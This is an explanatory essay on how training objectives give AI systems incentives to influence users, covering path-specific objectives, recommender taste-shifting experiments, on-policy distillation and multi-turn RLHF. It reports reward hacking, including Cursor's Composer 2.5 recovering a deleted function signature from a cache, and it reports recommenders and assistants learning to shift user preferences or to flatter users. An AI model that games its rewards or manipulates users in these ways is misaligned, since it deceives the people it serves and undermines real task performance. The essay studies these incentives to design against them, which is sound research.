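An accurate forecast can still do harm. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* contrasts predictions that someone is at high risk of long unemployment, which can become self-fulfilling, with predictions that a pneumonia patient is at low risk, which can be self-defeating because they mislead the staff who decide on treatment. Retraining would entrench the first kind of error but eventually expose the second, because the pneumonia patients would do worse than predicted.

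Suppose a hospital gives all its cancer patients a demanding treatment, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B survive the year. A model learns these figures, and doctors start withholding the treatment from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Survival in group B falls to 20%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, and after retraining it predicts 20% for group B, which is accurate and stable. Of every 100 patients in that group, 20 have died because of the model, but checking its accuracy would not reveal this. If the model's original predictions had stayed accurate for every group after doctors adopted it, no group's survival rate would have changed, and the doctors would have gained nothing by using it.

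With language models, a forecast can also affect outcomes through the text that trains later models. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 post on the alignment site of the AI company Anthropic, reports the finding in its title. If this holds widely, published predictions that future models will exploit their rewards could help cause them to do so.

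## Removing only the harmful causal paths, 2022 to 2024

A stop-gradient on the outcome removes all credit for what a forecast changes. That suits a forecaster, but people want an assistant to have effects, such as fixing bugs in their code or teaching them a subject. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing the credit for only some effects. The designer labels one part of the world as delicate, for example a user's political opinions. Training then rewards the agent for what its actions achieve by every other route, however far in the future, and computes the reward as if those actions had not affected the delicate part.

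### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the state delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't specify a good reward for it. They may not know what to reward, as with which political views a system should encourage. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading program would profit by moving a market price. The reward may also be unenforceable, as when an agent that rewrites its reward function also deletes the penalty for doing so. Part of the state is manipulable if deliberate pressure on it can easily do harm.

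Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose rarely damage it. A puzzle box, for example, is stable because fumbling with it doesn't open it, but it is still manipulable because pressing the right spots does. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, since most people can think for themselves and meet influences from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

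### Effects along chosen paths

In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the effect of an action along some causal paths but not others. The definition compares an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. Let $G'$ be the causal graph with only the chosen arrows left in. Each variable $X_i$ normally depends on its direct causes and on chance, $\epsilon_i$, through some function $f_i$. Pearl replaces that function with

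$$\bar f_i = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(G'),\ \overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i,\ \epsilon_i\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i(G')$ are the causes whose arrows to $X_i$ remain, and they respond to $a$ as usual. The other causes take the values $\overline{\mathrm{pa}}_i$ they would have had under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the action switches from $\bar a$ to $a$ in this modified model.

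Suppose the return $U$ depends on a delicate variable $Z$ and on the rest of the state, $S$, and the action affects both. Then

$$\text{total effect} = U(S_a, Z_a) - U(S_{\bar a}, Z_{\bar a}), \qquad \text{path-specific effect} = U(S_a, Z_{\bar a}) - U(S_{\bar a}, Z_{\bar a}).$$

To train an agent on the path-specific effect over many steps, the designer builds a modified model:

1. Draw a causal graph of actions, states and rewards, and split each state into a delicate part $Z_t$ and the rest, $S_t$.
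2. Delete every arrow into the delicate part from the present action, from later actions and from the rest of the state. Leave the arrows out of the delicate part in place.
3. Assume a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, so that only the present decision remains open, and choose a default action.
4. Simulate how the delicate part would develop after the default action.
5. Simulate each candidate action with the delicate part held to that course, add up the rewards, and reinforce the action with the highest total.

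Farquhar and colleagues proved that the total in the last step equals the path-specific effect plus a constant. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. They also proved that the modified model allows no control incentive over the delicate state, because the second step removes every path from the decision to that state.

They suggest estimating the natural course by simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or freezing that state at its present value. Even a rough estimate removes the incentive, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's action.

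Suppose that in the help-or-flatter example the user's mood is delicate and plain help is the default. The assistant can also give the lesson in describing problems clearly, which is rated 0.5 and raises day-two help from 0.6 to 0.9. In every case, the assistant helps on day two.

| Day one | Ordinary RL | Myopic optimization | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
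| flatter | 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
| lesson | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

Ordinary RL has no preference between the lesson and flattery, and myopic optimization passes up both. Only the path-specific objective singles out the lesson.

Planning with the current reward function would also favour the lesson, but it fails if a cheerful user asks easier questions. A path-specific objective handles this case by computing the questions from the mood the user would have had anyway. Farquhar and colleagues present several earlier schemes as special cases of path-specific objectives. Current-reward-function optimization treats the reward function as delicate and freezes it, while counterfactual rewards let it develop under a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate action from it.

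### Ice cream and news articles

The first experiment is a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, which is held at its present value when the agent evaluates a plan.

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns a return of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because barging gains it nothing in a model where the person doesn't move. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random on 10% of steps, so that it sometimes barged by accident. When it did, it took the short path, and its average return rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

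This agent is indifferent to where the person is, so it neither pulls the person out of the river nor stops someone who wants to go for a swim. An agent rewarded for keeping the person's position fixed would have a reason to do both.

For a second test, Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, with readers' preferences as the delicate state. The incentive to change those preferences came from copying the most accurate recommenders, so they changed the score used to choose which ones to copy to measure accuracy on readers whose preferences had followed their natural course. They ran 20 recommenders for 2,000 steps, copied the best every ten steps, and repeated this 100 times.

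All three ways of setting the natural course slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Simulating a random recommender as the default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

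None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues worry about a real version of this, in which the articles that best fit a reader's current views also radicalize the reader.

### How far recommenders move their users

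In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating a recommender's effects before its release, and they tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and most start near 130°. Users gradually shift toward tastes that they expect future content to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

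Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize it over the long run. The long-run recommender shifted almost all users' tastes to the same point. The immediate-engagement recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender, tastes stayed spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

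The table gives average totals per user. The last two columns score the same chosen items by the user's initial tastes and by the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

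The penalized versions maximize the sum of all three columns. This weakens the incentive to shift tastes but doesn't remove it, because engagement under the shifted tastes still counts. The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight. They chose the simulation so that a long-run recommender would benefit from shifting people's tastes, so the table can't show how often real recommenders benefit from doing so.

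Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same concern, which they call "user tampering", about recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues adapted one of Kasirzadeh and Evans's examples for their recommender, which can keep a viewer watching with either preferred or addictive programmes. They also describe a hypothetical viewer whom addictive programmes don't tempt. Scoring the recommender on what that viewer would watch would break the tie in favour of the preferred programmes, but the designer would have to know how such a viewer behaves.

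### Whose preferences should count?

Holding opinions to their natural course assumes that the natural course is the right standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare it with seven alternatives. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a cognitive state $\theta$ to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

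$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets an action change the person as well as the world, and the reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ lets the same event be worth different amounts to different selves. If no single policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide which selves count.

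Three examples show how the objectives differ. Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and a system could push him to become one, but he would be miserable as a poet. In the third example, a reader finds clickbait engaging once and is then disillusioned with everything the site recommends. The table shows what an optimal system does under each objective, with the clickbait example limited to two steps.

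| Objective | Standards that score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at that step | converts him | leaves him alone | clickbait on the last step |
| Final | the person's at the end | converts him | pushes him | news |
| Initial | the person's at the start | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait |
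| Myopic | the person's at that step, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait until disillusioned |
| Privileged | those of one self that the designer picks | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at that step, with influence on $\theta$ forbidden | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news |
| ParetoUD | those of every possible self | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news |

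The real-time objective corresponds to ordinary RL on live ratings. With three or more steps, converting Bob earns more reward than leaving him alone. The objective can also favor influence that both the original and the influenced self oppose. In another example, the original self prefers inaction to influence by 5 to 0, and the influenced self prefers it by 25 to 20. Leaving the person alone for three steps earns 15, while influencing them for two steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person against both selves' preferences, because the influenced self rates both options higher.

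Final reward gives the system still more reason to convert Bob, because his original view never counts. Initial reward protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it rewards the system for keeping him a believer.

The natural-shifts objective is roughly a path-specific objective that treats the whole cognitive state as delicate and takes inaction as the default. It still leads the system to make Derek miserable. Left alone, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so poetry scores well by his natural standards, and the system pushes him into it. The system gets no reward for changing Derek, so the change is a side effect and involves no control incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how $\theta$ develops compared with inaction. That definition captures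 what went wrong with Derek, and under it a path-specific objective can give an incentive for influence.

Myopic optimization doesn't avoid the problem either, and a system may be less myopic than it looks. Carroll and colleagues point out that YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by the watch time predicted for the whole session. It optimized one recommendation at a time, but the predicted watch time included the effects of later recommendations. They proved that if such a system keeps retraining on its own data and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that long-run reinforcement learning would find.

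The last two objectives in the table are the cautious ones. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy only if every self rates it at least as high as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other would not make one self better off without making another worse off. This allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves consider indecision the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But one dissenting self can block a policy, and in many settings the only policy left is to do nothing.

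Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the examples show only that each failure is possible. But one of their arguments doesn't depend on the numbers. The case of a trainer who nudges a tired person into exercise, which the person comes to enjoy, can have the same mathematical structure as the case of the system that converts Bob. Many people would welcome the trainer and object to the conversion, so no rule based on that structure alone can give the answer they want in both cases.

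### The graph, the simulator and the dividing line

The proof about control incentives applies to a real user only if the designer's graph is right. Suppose flattery raises the next day's rating by 0.5 in total, 0.1 through mood and 0.4 through trust, and the designer has marked only mood as delicate. Flattering on day one then scores $0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.3$, which is more than the score for helping twice.

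Training also needs a simulator, because experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects that unfold over several steps. The first day's conversation affects both the user's next problem and the user's mood. The objective combines the problem that follows from the actual conversation with the mood that would have followed from the default reply. No experiment can run the same conversation both ways, so the designer has to model at least one version. The model also has to track the delicate state, which is hard when that state is someone's beliefs.

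In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues fitted a model to 7,500 simulated histories and used it to score the unpenalized long-run recommender by users' natural tastes. The model estimated a score of 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, so someone relying on it would have chosen correctly between the two but could have thought the worse one was harmless.

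Even with a perfect graph and simulator, the designer has to decide what counts as delicate. In the news experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left out readers' loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly build loyalty by being good. Loyalty therefore drifted as much as before, and a recommender could still gain by losing the readers who were hard to predict. Marking more of the user as delicate can remove the incentive for useful influence. The lesson in describing problems scores 1.4 only because the designer counted mood as delicate and skill as ordinary. If skill were delicate too, the lesson would score $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, less than plain help, and the assistant would never teach.

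## Training on a model's own text without credit for later words, 2023 to 2026

A path-specific objective requires a causal model of the user and a decision about which effects should count. Language-model developers have adopted a less selective way of blocking credit, mainly because it reduces compute and makes training more stable. In on-policy distillation, a model trains on text it has written, a second model scores every word, and each word gets credit only for its own score. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using some form of it.

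### Where the gradient stops

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. Older versions used fixed texts and so suffered from exposure bias. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, instead followed DAgger and asked the teacher about the student's own text. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, works as follows:

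1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. At each position, the teacher takes the prompt and the student's words so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next word.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities diverge from the teacher's at each position, and averages the results.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce this average, treating the words already written as constants.

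Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the student's answer of $T$ tokens, $P_\theta$ the student and $Q$ the teacher. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{sg}(P_\theta)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is a divergence and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. The parameters affect both the student's probabilities at each position and the text it writes, but the gradient covers only the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they don't backpropagate through the student's sampling, and their reason is stability and computational cost. Zhang calls the result a semi-gradient. It is the direct term without the shift term.

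The students had 77 to 800 million parameters and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over the student sizes, the method improved on the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The method can also mix in fixed texts, but on the arithmetic task the students did best when trained only on their own texts.

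### A discount factor of zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, builds the method from reinforcement-learning software. It gives each word the student wrote a score,

$$r_t = \log Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is positive if the teacher considers the word likelier than the student does. Averaged over the words the student might write at that position, the score is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The forward divergence averages over the teacher's words instead.) Scoring only the word actually written also saves memory. *Muted Distillation* (2026) does this because a comparison over the full vocabulary wouldn't fit.

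The program then treats the scores as rewards and changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k\Big)\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this on average follows the gradient of the divergence between whole answers. Thinking Machines Lab sets $\gamma = 0$, which leaves only $r_t$ in the inner sum. In a footnote, the lab acknowledges that a higher value would be more mathematically correct but reports that none improved performance. The footnote gives no figures.

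The score $r_t$ also depends on the parameters, and programs usually treat it as a constant too. This separate stop-gradient doesn't affect credit for later words. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that it does no harm with the reverse divergence, because the omitted term is a constant that averages out, as the offset did in decoupled approval. With other divergences, the term doesn't average out. Students trained on the forward divergence without it fell to 0% on a tool-use test, but reached 59% when it was restored.

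On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who applied both methods to a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that further training on fixed texts would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, though this relies on extrapolating a trend. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

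### Three words and three kinds of credit

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher model's scores penalize the words that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text.

To compare the methods on a shortened example, suppose the student answers "Five cubes remain", and only one in ten of its answers to this question is right. Reinforcement learning on the final answer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the average reward of 0.1 to get the credit for each word. Training makes words with positive credit more probable and words with negative credit less probable.

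| Word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Credit, $\gamma = 0$ | Credit, $\gamma = 1$ | Credit from final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.6 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.1 |
| cubes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.69 | −0.1 |
| remain | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.69 | +0.69 | −0.1 |

Per-word distillation discourages "Five", has no effect on "cubes" and encourages "remain", which is a sensible way to finish the sentence after "Five cubes". With $\gamma = 1$, "cubes" gets credit for leading to "remain", and so does "Five", which halves its penalty.

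Reinforcement learning on the final answer discourages all three words equally. An answer that starts with "Five" is wrong however it ends, so the updates to the last two words cancel out over many samples. Only the update to the first word remains, but the program needs many answers to distinguish it from the noise.

A single score also doesn't show which word the student should write instead. Suppose the student's other options for the first word are "Four" and "None". It gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Penalizing "Five" in one sample raises "Four" three times as much as "None", because the probability taken from "Five" is divided among the other words in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them. The average update is better because it raises only "None". By a formula in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*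 (2026), it changes the raw scores behind the three probabilities by −0.14 for "Five", −0.19 for "Four" and +0.32 for "None".

### When steering towards easy text pays

With $\gamma = 0$, the student gets no credit for choosing a word that makes the rest of the answer easier to match. In a conversation, the later words include the user's next message, so the student also gets no credit for steering the user towards easier questions.

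If the gradient also passes through the sampling, steering can lower the loss, but only under certain conditions. In the earlier example with sentences that begin with A or B, the model came to avoid A because four words could follow it, which keeps the log loss on the next word at 1.39 however well the model has learned. A divergence from a teacher, by contrast, falls to zero when the student matches the teacher, even if the text is unpredictable, so a perfect student can't lower its loss by avoiding A.

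The incentive returns when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose the student is too small to learn all four followers of A and always writes the same one. Its reverse divergence is then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ after A and 0 after B. If $q$ is the probability that it begins with A, the divergence over both words is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5} + q\ln 4.$$

Per-word training ignores the last term when it updates the first word, so it settles at the teacher's value, $q = 0.5$. Training on the whole expression settles at $q = 0.2$, where the total is 0.47, compared with 0.69 at $q = 0.5$.

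With several teachers, even a student of unlimited capacity would favor words after which the teachers agree. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best student, judged on whole answers, weights each word by a factor that depends on all its possible continuations. The factor is 1 if the teachers agree about everything that follows, and lower if they don't. For example, two equally weighted teachers might both begin with A half the time and B half the time. After A, one picks a certain word 90% of the time and its only alternative 10%, while the other does the reverse. After B, they agree. The factor is then 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so the best student begins with A only 37.5% of the time.

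Per-word training removes the student's incentive to steer but copies whatever steering the teacher does. If ordinary RL has taught a teacher to flatter users on day one because this increases reward on day two, a student that matches it word by word will flatter them too. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse divergence "unhackable", but this means only that a low value always corresponds to behaviour the teacher favours. A student can also pick up the results of reinforcement learning quickly. In the lab's experiments, a model trained with 70 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics was used to teach a copy of the original model, which reached the same level in under 10 steps.

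### What dropping later credit costs

A student model trained word by word doesn't learn to avoid text that it handles badly. For example, a student too small to complete a certain kind of proof will still begin one as often as its teacher does.

In return, training is much less noisy. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived upper limits on the variance of the update. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the limit grows with $T^2$ for per-word credit and $T^4$ for whole-answer credit. At 1,000 tokens, the second limit is a million times the first, though the actual difference in variance may be far smaller.

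They also compared discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The student was a network with about 4,000 parameters, not a language model, and it moved a point along a line to one of two targets, with a separate teacher for each. With $\gamma = 0$, it learned to move towards both targets in all three runs. Intermediate values gave more scattered paths, and with $\gamma = 1$ the point often drifted off and settled in the wrong place. In several runs, the variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times as high as at smaller values. The experiment supports the argument about noise, but it doesn't measure how much a language model loses by ignoring later words.

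Zhang hypothesizes, but has not tested, that subtracting a learned forecast of the later scores could reduce the noise without changing the average update. If it worked, it would also bring back the incentive to steer.

Fu and colleagues found that a student language model sometimes fell into a loop, repeating a word such as "wait", and that this barely lowered its scores. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the teacher also assigns a high probability to more repetition. The later words in the loop score well too, so credit for them wouldn't obviously help, even though the failure looks at first like a result of short-sightedness. Such credit might even draw a weak student into loops, where it matches the teacher better than it does elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues note that MiniLLM, a 2023 method that differentiates through the sampling, relies on extra measures against high variance,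 reward hacking and a bias in answer length.

Fu and colleagues' remedy gives a word no credit for the words that follow it. At each position, it compares the student and teacher on the teacher's 32 most likely words instead of only the word written. The student's average score on five mathematics tests was 28.2 before training, 36.4 with ordinary per-word distillation and 41.7 with the remedy. The teacher scored 56.0. However, ignoring special tokens that the two models encode differently was enough to raise the score with ordinary distillation to 40.7, so much of the original shortfall was unrelated to credit.

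### Distillation at one turn, reward for the whole task

Developers can also combine per-word distillation with ordinary RL. Agarwal and colleagues did this in 2023, adding a reward for factually consistent summaries. In their formula, the gradient passes through the student's sampling for the reward but not for the distillation loss. LMSYS (2026) describes Miles, a training framework that offers distillation alone or with task rewards.

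Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more selective combination. Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer 2.5 is its programming model. One training run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, so a single bad call hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore adds a correction at the turn where the mistake happened:

1. The model works through a whole task, and at one point tries to call a tool that doesn't exist.
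2. The training process inserts a hint into the context of that turn, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
3. The model's probabilities with the hint serve as the teacher, and its probabilities without the hint as the student.
4. A distillation loss moves the student towards the teacher for that turn only, while ordinary RL continues to reward the run as a whole.

*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the general form, in which a model given extra information, such as a verified answer, acts as its own teacher. Cursor used hints to correct coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but its post doesn't compare results with and without the hints.

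The hints don't remove the incentives from the reward for the whole run. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated workarounds during training. In one case, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache instead of working it out. A correction at one turn can counteract such an incentive, but the result depends on the relative strength of the correction and the incentive.

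In the help-or-flatter example, ordinary RL rewards the probability $p$ of flattering on day one at a rate of 0.2. Suppose a hint not to flatter lowers the model's own probability of flattery to 0.1, and training maximizes

$$0.2p - w\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.1} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right],$$

where $w$ is the weight of the distillation loss. With $w = 1$, the assistant ends up flattering 12% of the time, and with $w = 0.1$, 45%. This calculation holds the teacher fixed. When the teacher is the same model with a hint, reinforcement learning that makes the student flatter more may do the same to the teacher, and the correction then weakens. The conflict could arise in practice, since Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of live users.

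## Single-turn and multi-turn reward from users, 2022 to 2026

Per-word distillation gives a word no credit for the words after it. Developers of chat models usually treat whole replies in a similar way. Someone rates the reply, and training reinforces it according to that rating, regardless of what the user does later. Several research groups see this as a defect because it discourages questions that help later in the conversation. Their methods credit a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes, which can also restore the incentive to manipulate the user.

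### One rating per reply

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to train models to follow instructions. It has three stages:

1. People see two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more confidently it predicts the choice. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring reply.
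3. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

All the words in a reply share its score, so early words get credit for later ones in the same reply, but this credit stops at the user's next message.

Let $h_j$ be the conversation up to and including the user's $j$th message, $m_j$ the assistant's reply, $r$ the rating and $K$ the number of turns. Single-turn training maximizes the first of these expressions, and multi-turn training the second:

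$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(h,m)\big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(h_j,m_j)\Big]$$

In single-turn training, the conversation so far comes from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ that the update treats as fixed. In multi-turn training, the assistant's earlier replies helped produce that conversation, so the gradient has a shift term for each reply's effect on the user. Many multi-turn methods replace the sum of rewards across turns with one score for the finished conversation.

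Suppose a user asks for a flight to Lisbon without mentioning dates or a budget. The assistant can guess a flight, ask for the missing details, or praise the user's taste in cities and then guess. It offers a revised flight on the second turn and books one on the third. Guessing leads to flights that suit the user poorly, and flattery adds 0.3 to the ratings on the second and third turns. The last two columns show values minus the average over the three options, which many training programs also subtract.

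| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total | Single-turn credit | Multi-turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| ask | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| flatter, then guess | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.2 |

With single-turn reward, the assistant learns to guess, and with multi-turn reward, it learns to flatter the user and then guess. The later ratings are the same in the last two rows, although one user has a suitable flight and the other is only in a good mood, so a method that relies on those ratings can't distinguish useful influence from manipulation. If the later reward depended on whether the flight fitted the user's dates and budget, asking would earn the most reward.

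### Evidence for crediting later turns

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that some replies are hard to judge on their own. A direct answer usually looks better than a request for details. The request may be better when the assistant knows too little, but a rater can't tell without seeing the user's response and how the assistant uses it. Similarly, a seller's high opening price can look like a mistake until the negotiation ends.

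In their main test, a language model teaches a simulated student without knowing whether the student prefers discussion or lectures. For the single-turn baseline, a larger model judged which of two replies was better for the conversation as a whole. This is close to approval, because the judge had to predict a reply's effects. The multi-turn version compared finished conversations instead. Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the multi-turn teacher in 55% of pairs for models with 770 million parameters, and in 82% for models with 3 billion. A new algorithm by Lang and colleagues, which keeps comparing the model's own conversations with one another instead of using a fixed reward model, beat the single-turn teacher in 72% of pairs for the smaller models and over 90% for the larger ones. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, so these figures measure how well each method fits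 those preferences, not how much a real student would learn.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user for a few more turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{reward}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[\,S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + E\,\big].$$

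Here $S$ measures success at the task, such as the accuracy of the final solution. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $E$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Averaged over three tasks, the best trained versions scored 18.5% higher on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity. The task gains were small in absolute terms. One version solved 13% of coding problems, up from 11%, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, up from 12.5%. Interactivity was part of the reward, so its larger rise is unsurprising. On a document-writing task, training that looked one to three turns ahead worked better than training that scored each reply immediately, so some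 of the improvement came from crediting replies for their effects on later turns.

In a study with 201 paid participants, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The engagement term could cause problems in longer use, because it rewards the model for drawing people in and only the capped penalty on tokens counteracts this.

How to divide credit among the turns is a separate choice. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods in eight environments with simulated users. In one, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of, and a question that narrows down the answer earns no reward itself. When each turn got only its own reward, training collapsed. The best scheme gave every turn in a conversation equal credit, based on a score in which early successes counted more. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.565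 over the environments, compared with 0.508 when the score ignored timing. Crediting each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards gave 0.554, so the division among turns mattered less than how the whole conversation was scored. In the guessing game, the model scored 0.78 with real people and 0.56 with the simulated user, because the real people gave more helpful hints.

A method from August 2026 uses both kinds of credit. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, call it Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment. It trains customer-service agents, which may send several messages and use several tools before the user speaks again. The user's next reaction credits only the segment just before it. The final outcome, which a program checks in the company's database, credits every segment:

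$$A_{\text{segment}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{\text{reaction}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

A reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for. It counts as −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes the goal, and as 0 if the message is vague. The program then takes the scores from several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average from each and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

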